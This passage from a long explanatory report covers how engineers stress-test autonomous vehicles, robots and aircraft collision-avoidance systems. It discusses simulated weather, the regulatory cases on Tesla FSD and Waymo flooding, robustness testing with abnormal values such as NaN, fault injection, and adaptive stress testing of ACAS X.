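| 50 mm/h | 28 m | 31.2 mm/h | 38% |

The measured means come from *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), which examines how well simulated rain represents real rain. *REHEARSE-3D* also presents 10, 25 and 50 mm/h as measured values, so the intensity may have varied between sessions or across the track. A sensor that passed at "50 mm/h" may have been tested in little more than 30 mm/h.

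The short stretch of heavy rain also makes the test easier. If a target stands 112 metres away and rain at a true 50 mm/h fills only 28 metres of that distance, an attenuation of 0.004 per metre leaves about 80% of the lidar signal. Natural rain would fill the whole distance and leave about 41%. Engineers can correct for this in a calculation, but readers won't know about the difference if the test report states only the rain's intensity.

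Drop size also affects how much light the rain blocks. If a nozzle makes drops half as wide as natural ones, the same volume of water forms eight times as many drops, each with a quarter of the cross-section, and together they block twice as much light. Drops from a low sprinkler may also fall more slowly than natural rain, so more of them are in the air at once. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* describes a climatic chamber where testers estimated the rain's intensity from the water flow and the area instead of measuring it, even though different nozzles could change the size and pattern of the drops.

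Fog has similar problems. The droplets in a chamber may differ in size from natural ones, and they may settle or evaporate within minutes. *Fog-FWL* leaves natural fog to future work, so any method that succeeds on its data still has to prove itself outdoors. (Software can also add fog to clear recordings, as a pipeline in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) does.)

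Companies test in real snow by sending fleets to cold places. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has taken its cars to Michigan and upstate New York, where snow covers lane markings and other cars throw up slush. But engineers can't repeat a snowfall to check whether a repair worked. The best approach is probably to find problems on winter roads and then reproduce them in a chamber, where engineers can change one condition at a time.

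### Consumer tests in the wet

In 2021 the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested driver-assistance systems in simulated rain. Its engineers fitted cars with a tank and a nozzle that sprayed the windscreen in front of the camera. In the wet runs, cars with automatic emergency braking hit a stationary dummy vehicle 17% of the time at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. Cars with lane-keeping assistance left their lane 69% of the time.

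The spray wetted the windscreen but left the air ahead of the car clear, so the test showed how a system performs when its camera looks through wet glass, but not how it handles rain between the car and its target. The cars were 2020 models, so the figures are weak evidence about cars on sale in 2026.

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe up to five stars for safety, traditionally ran its automatic-braking tests in good weather. The rules called for a dry track, no rain, more than a kilometre of visibility and no driving towards the sun. Testing this way makes the results repeatable and fair to manufacturers, but it excludes most of the conditions in the table of sensor problems above.

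Euro NCAP's 2026 protocols divide the rating into safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. The crash-avoidance part now adds variations to the standard scenarios to check how robust a system is. This gives manufacturers a reason to make their systems work outside ideal conditions. The star rating still combines so many results that a buyer can't tell from it how well a car brakes in heavy rain.

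### Tesla and the cars that did not notice the glare

No sensor works in all weather, so a machine also has to detect when visibility is too poor for its sensors. This is the subject of an American investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and added software meant to detect poor visibility and warn the driver.

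The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD software in October 2024 after reports of four crashes. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had counted nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another, and it planned to examine six more incidents. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software in the crashes it reviewed did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle in front or never detected it.

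Tesla began work on an update to the warning software on June 28, 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so nine may be too low. The count also can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times FSD worked properly in glare or fog.

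It is hard to decide how easily such a warning should trigger. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in 1% of driving minutes, and the software catches 95% of those minutes but also gives a false warning in 2% of the good ones. In 10,000 minutes it gives 95 correct warnings and 198 false ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings are false. Drivers may learn to ignore them. But if engineers make the software less sensitive, it will miss more of the dangerous minutes.

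On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In several of them, it asked for the figures that a sensor stress test should produce: the greatest distance at which FSD detects objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and the time between an obstruction coming into view and the driver receiving an alert. NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". It listed public statements, including Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asked whether they were accurate.

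On August 6, NHTSA gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the questions, including the one about the radar document (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Answers to the questions about detection distances and alert times were still due on August 12. In August the engineering analysis was still open, and it could end in a recall or be closed without one.

### Waymo and the water that the car did see

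Unlike the software in the Tesla crashes, a Waymo car detected a problem on April 20, 2026, but drove on. The car, with nobody on board, had come to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that Waymo filed with NHTSA, it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and proceeded. The water was too deep, and the trade outlet TTNews reported in *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* that the car ended up in the floodwater.

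Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive that same day, and on April 24 its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. On higher-speed roads, these cars may slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. Waymo estimated that all the recalled vehicles had this defect. According to the recall report, entering such water can cause a loss of control. Waymo left the report's field for the cause blank.

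Waymo's interim remedy changed the operational design domain. The company used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from higher-speed roads when and where the risk of flooding was elevated. Every affected car had these restrictions by the end of April 20, without a visit to a garage. The final remedy was still under development on May 11, when NHTSA acknowledged the recall in a letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The agency told Waymo in the letter to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

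This car might have passed a test of its perception software alone, such as one that required the software to report water at least 40 metres ahead. The failure was in how the car responded after detecting the water. To catch it, engineers would have to test the whole car and judge where it stopped. For example, they might fill a dip in a test road to depths of 2, 10, 30 and 60 centimetres, and require the car to keep going through the shallowest water and stop before the deepest.

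The right decision is harder than it looks in hindsight, because most water on roads is shallow and the surface hides the depth. A car that stopped for every puddle on a 40 mph road would hold up traffic and risk being hit from behind. But if driving into a flood is 1,000 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the car should stop whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds about one in 1,000. If stopping is dangerous enough that driving into a flood is only 20 times as bad, the threshold rises to about 5%. Waymo described what the car detected as "potentially untraversable", which suggests a chance above the first threshold and possibly above the second.

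Sometimes it is unclear which part failed. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a later Waymo recall of cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Waymo's description allowed that the cars might fail to recognise the zone or might wrongly prioritise avoiding other hazards. Better cameras might help with the first problem but would not help with the second.

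### Does staying out of bad weather solve the problem?

Withdrawing from bad weather is a good way to reduce risk quickly. Waymo could restrict its whole fleet within hours, long before it had a software repair ready to test. The risk from floods is the chance of encountering a flooded road multiplied by the chance of handling it badly. If the restrictions prevented 95% of these encounters, the fleet would have one-twentieth as many flood accidents, even with the same software.

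The remaining encounters would be as dangerous as before, however, and the restrictions depend on someone predicting those encounters. Weather can also change during a trip. A delivery robot can wait on the pavement for a fog bank to pass, but a car on a motorway can't stop in its lane, where the next driver may not see it. The machine has to detect that conditions have moved outside its limits, which NHTSA doubts Tesla's system can do, and it must still sense its surroundings well enough to reach a safe place. Engineers therefore need to test outside the operational design domain as well as inside it.

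Tesla can't withdraw its customers' cars as Waymo can withdraw its own taxis, but it could prevent FSD from engaging in fog. When a taxi company suspends service in a storm, people who still need to travel may drive themselves. Whether that is safer depends on how human drivers compare with the machine in the same conditions, and a record of fair-weather trips doesn't provide that comparison.

Waymo's restrictions were a sensible interim measure, but they do not replace fixing how the car responds to water. Weather forecasts cannot predict every flood, since a burst water main can flood a 40 mph road in clear weather.

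## Feeding abnormal data to the software

Fog and floodwater leave the software with poor information, but the data usually looks normal. A loose cable, a failing sensor or a bug in another program can produce data that makes no sense, such as a wheel speed of 400 metres per second or a negative distance. In robustness testing, the oldest kind of algorithmic stress test, engineers deliberately feed the software such values and watch what happens. They developed the method on ordinary computers before trying it on robots.

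### A dictionary of awkward values

A program uses the operating system by calling its functions. To read a file, for example, it calls "read" and supplies the file, a memory address for the data and the number of bytes to read. A faulty program might supply a null pointer, an address that points nowhere. A robust function then returns an error code, while a fragile one crashes the program and sometimes the whole computer.

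Researchers at Carnegie Mellon built a tool called Ballista to find the fragile functions. They gave it a short list of test values for each type of data (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998, *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*). The list for integers included 0, 1, −1, the largest integer the computer can store, and numbers just above and below powers of two. Ballista then called each function with every combination of values. The function "read" had 13, 15 and 16 values for its three inputs, which made 3,120 tests. Functions share types of data, so lists for 20 types were enough to test 233 functions.

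The lists also contained ordinary values. On several operating systems, a request to write zero bytes succeeds regardless of the other inputs. A tester who tried only strange lengths such as zero would not discover that writing ten bytes from a null pointer crashes the program.

Ballista's oracle counted a test as a failure if the program crashed or hung. This saved the researchers from working out the right response to thousands of calls, but the oracle missed functions that reported success when they should have reported an error.

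On ten operating systems, between 42% and 63% of the functions failed at least one test. The average failure rate per function ranged from 9.99% on IBM's AIX to 22.69% on QNX, and three of the ten systems had a function that could crash the whole machine. The project eventually covered 30 systems and found 57 functions where a single bad call could cause such a crash, according to Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues in *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*.

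As with other stress tests, these percentages do not predict failure rates in service, and Kropp and colleagues did not intend them to. Some of the failures did not violate the standard. For example, the function "longjmp", which makes the program jump to a given address, failed every test on one system, but the standard did not require it to handle a bad address without failing.

### Why robots need more than single calls

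A tester can call most operating-system functions one at a time, but the delivery robot's planner does little until it has a map, a destination and a position. A bad speed sent to a newly started planner may therefore have no effect. Timing also matters, because a correct message that arrives half a second late can do as much harm as a wrong one. Mismatched sensor timing probably contributed to the loss of the Schiaparelli Mars lander.

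Feedback causes the most trouble for the tester. The robot's controller sends power to the wheels, reads the resulting speed, and adjusts the power. If a tester replaces the live sensor messages with a recording, the reported speed no longer changes when the controller adjusts the power. If the recorded speed stays too low, the controller keeps adding power. The test shows how the controller behaves when its sensor readings are disconnected from the wheels, but not how it handles one bad reading on a working robot.

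### How ASTAA alters a running robot

Carnegie Mellon's tool ASTAA (Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures) changes individual messages while the robot is running, which keeps the feedback loop working. Engineers first describe the message formats and write safety invariants, which are conditions that must hold whatever the inputs. One might be that the robot never moves while its emergency stop is on. Others involve time, such as a rule that the cooling fans can't be off for more than ten seconds while the motors are on.

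ASTAA then generates test cases, each specifying a message type, a field within it, start and end times, and a replacement value. It picks the times at random and takes the values from a dictionary like Ballista's. Between 12.0 and 12.5 seconds after the start, a test case for the delivery robot might replace the speed in every wheel-sensor message with an invalid value. At 20 messages a second, this changes ten messages. All other data gets through unchanged, so the robot has started properly, has its map, and still gets real positions and times. After 12.5 seconds the true speeds return, and the engineers can see whether the robot recovers.

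Engineers have to reroute traffic through ASTAA to intercept messages on a shared network. This can be difficult, so they use simpler methods where possible. For example, a planner that only turns inputs into a path may have no feedback loop of its own, in which case they can run it alone on an altered recording. More than half of the bugs came from testing subsystems this way.

A monitor checks the invariants and looks for crashes and hangs as the robot runs. After a failure, the log may contain thousands of messages, most of them irrelevant. ASTAA shortens the log by delta debugging, which means removing part of it, replaying the rest and checking whether the failure still occurs. If a single message out of 4,096 is responsible, and replay is reliable, about twelve halvings will isolate it. Another algorithm then works out which fields in the remaining messages trigger the failure, and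 with what values.

Replay isn't possible for every system. Repeating the original test case may not reproduce the failure either, because noise and timing vary between runs. Developers then have to work from the full log.

### What five years of testing found

Hutchison and colleagues tested 17 systems over five years, including humanoid robots, industrial arms, and vehicles for land, sea and air. Their 2018 analysis covers more than 150 bugs from 11 projects. The researchers classified 133 of them by the other messages needed to expose them:

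| Other messages needed | Bugs |
|---|---|
| None | 59 |
| Start-up messages before the bad value | 36 |
| Further messages after the bad value | 14 |
| Both | 24 |

A test that sent one bad message to an idle program would have missed 74 of the 133 bugs (56%). In one vehicle, the speed limit failed only in reverse, because the software compared a negative speed with a positive limit. Without start-up messages to put the vehicle into reverse, the tester would not have found this bug.

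The bad data was usually simple. For 42% of the bugs, one bad value sent once in one field was enough. Another 22% needed changes to several fields, but only in a single message. Many bugs occurred only when 10 to 14 fields met certain conditions, but normal operation already satisfied most of those conditions. Suppose a bug needs one impossible value and 13 ordinary fields that each have an even chance of being right. A tester who fills in those 13 fields at random will succeed about once in 8,192 attempts, while a tester who alters a suitable live message has to change only one field.

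About 69% of the bugs caused a crash or a hang. But many of the systems had no safety specification, so crashes and hangs were often all that the monitor could detect. In one system that did have a specification, 64% of the bugs violated it without causing a crash or a hang. In a moving machine, these violations can be worse than a crash, since a robot whose software crashes may stop.

*The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, a 2021 follow-up by Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, reported that 22 of the 27 bugs in an unmanned ground vehicle were revealed only by invariants. The vehicle was the only commercial or defence system in that analysis that came with a concrete safety specification. The systems are confidential, so readers can't tell whether this vehicle also produced the 64% figure. Either way, each figure describes a single machine and may not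 hold for others.

### The robot that was never too fast

One of the most useful values in the dictionary is "not a number", or NaN, which computers store when a calculation has no meaningful answer, such as zero divided by zero. The 1998 version of Ballista did not include it in its list of decimal numbers. The delivery robot could easily produce a NaN itself. If it calculates speed as distance divided by time, it will divide zero by zero when it is standing still and receives two messages with the same time stamp.

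Any test of whether NaN is greater than, less than or equal to another value returns false. Hutchison and colleagues found a robot whose speed limit failed for this reason. With a limit of 1.7 metres per second, the rule might be:

if speed > 1.7, slow down

At 2.5 metres per second, the check for whether the speed is over the limit returns true, and the robot slows down. If the speed is NaN ("not a number"), the check returns false however fast the robot is moving. In the test, the software therefore never registered the robot as over the limit, and the robot kept accelerating.

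A programmer could write the same rule the other way round, as "if speed ≤ 1.7, carry on; otherwise slow down". The two versions do the same thing for ordinary numbers. For NaN, both comparisons are false, but in the second version a false result makes the robot slow down. Input checks need the same care. A planner that rejects any speed above 3 metres per second will catch the value of 400 but let NaN through, whereas one that accepts only speeds from 0 to 3 will reject both.

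A NaN can also affect calculations long after the message that contained it, because ordinary arithmetic with NaN gives NaN. Suppose the robot smooths its speed by adding 90% of the previous estimate to 10% of the latest reading. A single reading of 400 metres per second raises the estimate by about 40 metres per second, but after 50 more messages, or 2.5 seconds, only about 0.2 metres per second of that increase remains. A single NaN makes every later estimate NaN until someone resets the program.

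Something similar seems to have happened to a driverless racing car in October 2020, which turned right at the start of its lap and hit a wall (Engadget, *Roborace engineer explains why a driverless racecar drove into a wall*, 2020). *Why that autonomous race car crashed straight into a wall*, in The Drive, quotes an engineer on the team. According to the engineer, the steering signal had become NaN on an earlier lap, while a human was driving. The steering then locked to the right, but the accelerator still worked. Both articles rely on the engineer's Reddit post, which did not explain where the NaN came from.

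Zizyte and colleagues found that negative or NaN speeds got past the speed limits of several robots. They suspected that programmers had tested for "not (speed < limit)". That test would miss negative speeds, since −5 is below any positive limit, but it would catch NaN. Testing for "speed > limit" would miss both.

They also found that ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, could exceed its speed limit without any abnormal input. It kept the speed along each axis below the limit but did not check the combined speed. With a limit of 5 metres per second, a drone moving north at 4 and east at 4 travels at about 5.7.

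Very large numbers can make a program hang. One robot's software brought angles into the usual range by repeatedly subtracting a full turn, about 6.28 radians. In the common 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 10¹⁷ are 16 apart, so subtracting 6.28 from 10¹⁷ and rounding gives 10¹⁷ again, and the loop never ends. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) describes a robot arm that swung round like a windmill after receiving an infinite joint angle.

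### Would anyone ever send that value?

Abnormal inputs that developers consider unrealistic can still occur in practice. ASTAA found that one robot would accept an unlimited negative angle for its arm, which could drive the arm into the robot's own base. The developers dismissed the input as implausible. They fixed the bug only after they triggered it by accident on the real robot a few weeks later and the arm seriously damaged an expensive tool at its end.

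Hutchison and colleagues argue that if a single bad value can trigger a bug during otherwise normal operation, the bug is likely to appear in use. The arm shows that this can happen, but the general argument is weak. A single NaN might occur every day or never, depending on the sensors and the rest of the code, and ASTAA did not measure how often one occurs.

A more direct reply is to check whether the bad value can get in from outside. Katz, Zizyte and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Inside Out Testing*, start with a bug in a small unit of code and work outwards, looking for an input at an external interface that triggers it. If they find one, the developers can no longer assume that the surrounding code will block the bad value.

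The effort needed for a repair also matters. When a few lines of code can remove a dangerous failure, there is little point in arguing about how often it would happen. Hutchison and colleagues judged that checks on individual values could have prevented 58 of the bugs. Checks that values agree with one another, such as checking that an image's width times its height matches the amount of data, could have prevented 40. Only 14 of the bugs would have escaped both kinds of check.

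After the software rejects a bad value, the robot still needs a way to proceed without a valid one. It can wait if it is at the kerb, but if it is halfway across the road, it may be safer to briefly use the last valid speed and finish crossing. Engineers have to test that fallback as well.

### Injecting errors that look normal

If the perception software overlooks a car, a range check can't catch the error, because the planner still receives a valid list of objects. Researchers therefore also inject believable errors and judge the result by how the vehicle drives.

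Testing with random errors may reveal little. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) tested two driving systems, Apollo and DriveAV, by putting random faults into the outputs of their software modules. None of these faults led to a hazardous situation, because later messages and control actions compensated for them. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) first identified which control actions would be unsafe in which situations, then injected faults at those points in openpilot, a driver-assistance program. This covered more hazards than injecting random faults did. A vehicle that survives thousands of random faults may therefore still be vulnerable to one at the wrong moment.

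Testers also have to show that the fault caused the accident. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) did this in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* by running Apollo with and without each fault and comparing the results. Their faults included cracked lenses, raindrops and lidars knocked out of position. When they repeated the tests on a physical car, they reproduced more than 60% of the safety violations from the simulator. That is good evidence that many were real problems, but a developer should still confirm a simulated failure before redesigning the car because of it.

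Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, skipped the sensors and altered the information passed from perception to control. Their simulated car had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five other cars had right of way. They compared 8,695 runs without injected errors with 9,661 runs in which errors could occur. The odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high in the latter. Since only about 1% of the baseline runs ended in a collision, this means an increase to between 3% and 4%. The size of the effect depended on the error:

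| Injected error | Collision odds compared with baseline |
|---|---|
| A real car goes missing | 5.20 times |
| Part of the view goes blank | 4.92 times |
| Cars appear at the wrong angle | 2.52 times |
| A non-existent car appears | 2.23 times |
| Information arrives late | 1.81 times |
| Cars appear at the wrong distance | 1.46 times (not statistically significant) |

A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of one. Rotating the perceived positions 25° to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, while rotating them left made no significant difference. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the layout of the junction, where all the traffic came from the left. The ranking of these faults could change at another junction, or with a more sophisticated controller than the simple one in the study.

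The study also reports that the average closest distance to another car fell from 8.62 to 7.02 metres. The injected errors can't explain the whole fall. In half of the test conditions, the program decided once, at the start of each run, whether to inject a permanent error. The chance was 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, depending on the condition, and averaged 18.2%, so about four-fifths of these runs contained no injected error. Even if every run with an error had a closest distance of zero, the average would have fallen by only about 1.57 metres (0.182 × 8.62). The reported fall for these conditions was 1.73 metres, so something else must have differed between the two sets of runs.

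The collision results are more convincing because the odds of a collision rose with the chance of an error. The odds did not change significantly when that chance was 1% or 5%, but they were 2.36 times the baseline at 10% and 8.53 times at 50%. The overall figure of 3.09 probably understates the danger of an error that actually occurs, since many of the runs had none.

### Failures that abnormal data cannot reveal

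Hutchison and colleagues had no data to compare ASTAA with ordinary testing. ASTAA found real bugs, but the study doesn't show how many of them a good set of conventional tests would also have found, or at what cost. Most of the systems were prototypes, and finished products may have fewer such bugs. The 2021 follow-up found violations in more mature systems and in widely available open-source robots, which suggests that the problem doesn't disappear.

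The monitor can only detect violations of rules that someone has written. Most of the systems the Carnegie Mellon team tested had no testable safety specification, so the team inferred some rules from manuals and normal behaviour. One rule flagged a gap between messages three times as long as the longest normal one. This can reveal a stalled program, but testers can't use it to work out how much room a robot should leave a cyclist. According to Zizyte and colleagues, the safety standard UL 4600 requires both fault injection and monitoring during operation, but does not require engineers to use them together.

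Newer tools test a wider range of inputs. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot software testing, covers several that use fuzzing, the automatic generation of many varied inputs. RVFuzzer changes a vehicle's control settings and uses any resulting instability to guide which settings it tries next. Researchers have used RoboFuzz to inject false distance readings that fit the robot's surroundings, so that a simple range check would not reject them.

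Learned perception can fail even when its input data is valid. Koopman's examples include software that missed a person standing next to a light pole. The camera worked and every pixel had a permitted value, so testing with a dictionary of exceptional values would not have revealed the failure. To find failures like this, testers have to search valid scenes for the dangerous ones.

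## Searching simulations for scenarios that end in failure

When a simulated cyclist swerves in front of a delivery robot, some combinations of the cyclist's speed, the timing and angle of the swerve, and the road's grip end in a collision even though each value is within its normal range. A program constructs corner cases by searching for these combinations.

With ten possible values for each of the four quantities, there are only 10,000 combinations, and a simulator could run them all. But if a simulated cyclist can go left, right or straight on at each of 50 time steps, there are about 7 × 10²³ possible paths. No computer can try every one, so the program has to search for paths that end in failure.

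Testing only the hardest case is not enough. A robot that starts at −20 °C will probably start at −10 °C, but according to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), testers generally can't assume that driving software that passes a hard test will also pass an easier one. The robot's planner might wait for a fast cyclist and pass, then set off in front of a slower one and fail.

### Scoring how close a run came to failure

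If the search program records only whether each run passed or failed, a thousand passes don't help it choose the next scenario. Falsification therefore uses a score, called robustness, that measures how close the system came to breaking a requirement in each run.

Suppose the robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres from any cyclist. The score for a run is the smallest distance between them in metres, minus 0.5. If the cyclist passes at 1.7 metres, the run scores 1.2, and a pass at 0.6 metres scores 0.1. A score below zero means the robot broke the requirement. The program repeatedly changes the cyclist's behaviour and reruns the simulation, searching for a lower score.

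Requirements with several parts need rules for combining scores. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a formal language for conditions that have to hold over time. "And" takes the lower of two scores and "or" takes the higher, while "always" takes the lowest score over a period and "eventually" takes the highest. They also divide each score by a typical size for the quantity it measures, because otherwise half a metre and half a second would count the same.

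Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, contrast falsification with formal verification. Formal verification can prove that a mathematical model never breaks a requirement, but it has difficulty with large systems. Falsification needs only a simulator and can handle much larger systems. If it finds no failure, however, there may be none to find, or the search may have missed it.

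Falsification also tends to find absurd events. A cyclist who turns and rides straight at the robot will produce a very low score. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. Failures like these are nearly always possible, and engineers can't do much about them.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead of the worst one. The simulator contains the system under test and its environment, which is everything else in the simulation. At each time step the environment receives a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a turn of a cyclist's handlebars or an error in a measured position. The tester supplies a probability model, p(x | s), which gives the likelihood of each disturbance x in simulation state s. Engineers can write this model from experience or fit it to recorded data.

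The likelihood of a whole run is the product of the likelihoods of its disturbances. The search tries to make this product as large as possible, on condition that the run ends in a failure:

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T−1 | s_T−1), where s_T is a failure

Lee and colleagues treat the search as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step an agent sees the current state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. In this case the agent is the robot's opponent, and its actions are the disturbances. Its reward is:

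- log p(x | s) at each step before the end
- a fixed bonus, R, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the miss distance

The logarithms turn the product into a sum, which suits reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn by trial and error to maximise a total reward. The miss distance guides the agent towards a failure before it has found one. The bonus must be large enough that an unlikely crash earns more reward than a likely safe run. A more violent crash earns no extra reward, so once the agent has found a crash, it can increase its reward only by finding a likelier one.

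Suppose that two ten-step runs both end with the bicycle hitting the robot because the camera misjudged the cyclist's position. The camera's errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ, so an error of x has a log-likelihood of −x²/(2σ²) plus a constant. The first run has one 4σ error and no others, which lowers its log-likelihood by 4²/2 = 8 compared with an error-free run. The second has three 2σ errors, which lower it by 3 × 2²/2 = 6. The second run is therefore e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the first, so the search selects it. If the second run needed five 2σ errors to cause the crash, its log-likelihood would be lowered by 10, and the search would select the run with the single large error.

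The constants cancel in this example only because both runs have ten steps. Each extra step adds another constant, whose value depends on the unit of measurement. Changing from metres to centimetres lowers the log-likelihood of every error by about 4.6, so the choice of unit could change whether a ten-step crash or an eleven-step crash is rated more likely.

Lee and colleagues also assume that disturbances at different moments are independent. A smear on the lens can break this assumption by shifting the cyclist's apparent position the same way in every frame. The three 2σ errors are then a single event, and the crash is far more likely than the model estimates.

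Even with a perfect model, the most likely failing run may not belong to the most common kind of failure. A crash that can happen in a million slightly different ways may be more common overall than one that can happen in only one way, even if that one way is more likely than any of the million. Estimating a failure rate from the failures a search finds therefore requires separate statistical methods.

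### Steering a simulator by its random seeds

Many simulators don't let outside programs read or set their internal state. Lee and colleagues tested an aircraft system that they received as compiled software, which kept its state hidden, so they controlled the simulator's random numbers instead.

Computers produce random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. At each step, the search program supplies a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from the probability model. The simulator then returns the likelihood of that disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. To return to an earlier moment, the program resets the simulator and replays the seeds that led there.

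The program chooses seeds by Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree in which every branch is a seed it has tried at a particular moment. Starting from the root, it repeatedly follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n)

Q is the average reward collected from that branch onwards, N is the number of visits to the branching point, and n is the number of times the program has taken this branch. The second term favours branches the program has rarely taken, and the constant c sets how strongly it favours them. The program also adds new seeds as visits accumulate. In the aircraft study, it allowed about 0.5 × N^0.85 seeds at each branching point, or roughly 25 after 100 visits.

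When the program reaches a point not yet in the tree, it adds that point and finishes the run with random seeds. It then updates the averages along the path and records the best complete run so far.

This works with almost any simulator, but it gives the program only crude control. Seeds 41 and 42 produce unrelated disturbances, so the program can't make a promising swerve slightly sharper and can only reuse the old seed or try another.

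### Near misses between simulated aircraft

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a collision avoidance system that tells the pilots to climb or descend, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a new system the FAA was developing. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

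The disturbances were the pilots' changes of speed, climb rate and direction, and the probability of each change came from a statistical model fitted to radar recordings of US airspace. The sensors had no noise. The simulated pilots kept flying as they had intended for five seconds after an instruction from ACAS X, then obeyed it perfectly. They took three seconds to respond to any further instruction.

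The researchers used a tree search to look for near mid-air collisions in 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found one in 18 of the encounters. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, with 1,000 runs each, they found 25. When they repeated the two-aircraft test using random sampling and the same computing time, they found none.

The aircraft started on courses likely to bring them close together, and the search then looked for flying that would make ACAS X fail, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In almost six million randomly sampled encounters with a later prototype, the probability of a near mid-air collision was about one in 5,700. A longer search might also have found failures among the other 82 encounters, so the result doesn't show that they were safe.

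The most useful discovery was that in some three-aircraft encounters, ACAS X assigned all three aircraft the same climb rate, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The systems on board coordinate in pairs, and each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two. The ACAS X developers already knew that pairwise coordination could cause this problem, so finding it independently is good evidence that the search works.

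Other failures depended on very unusual flying. In some, two aircraft were approaching each other at different heights, and one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other just before they passed. Lee and colleagues believe that real pilots do this even less often than the model predicts, partly because ACAS X alerts pilots to nearby traffic before it gives an instruction. The simulation left out these early alerts. Developers could make the system intervene earlier in such cases, but it would then give more unnecessary alerts.

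### Finding where the new system is worse

ACAS X was meant to replace an older system called TCAS. A replacement can be safer overall and still fail in situations that the old system handled well. Differential adaptive stress testing looks for these situations by running two simulators side by side, one for each system, with the same seeds.

The agent earns the bonus R if the new system fails and loses R if the old one does. When neither fails, the reward is higher the closer the new system comes to failure and the further the old one stays from it. The reward also includes the log-likelihoods of both runs. The tree search doesn't change, because it still supplies seeds and receives a single reward.

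The two simulations are identical until the systems give different instructions. After that, the aircraft are in different positions, and the simulated pilots can fly differently even with the same seed. Some of the difference in outcome may therefore come from the pilots.

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters, with 3,000 runs for each, and kept the ten best runs from every encounter. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 contained a near mid-air collision under ACAS X, and these came from 10 encounters. When they swapped the roles of the two systems and looked for failures of TCAS, they found 39, from 22 encounters.

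This result is weak evidence that ACAS X is safer, although they call it reassuring. Even if all the runs were independent, a split at least as uneven as 39 to 28 would occur by chance about one time in five. The random samples are much stronger evidence. In three large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54%.

The differential search was more useful for showing where ACAS X was weaker. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS. This avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time if an aircraft is climbing fast and turning at the same time. TCAS had trouble when it reversed its instructions. In one encounter, each response came so late that the aircraft had already crossed in altitude, and following the instruction brought them back together.

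The US aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018, and Lee and colleagues report that their results contributed to its certification case. Researchers still use adaptive stress testing. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), for example, applies it to ships.

### Pedestrians at a crosswalk

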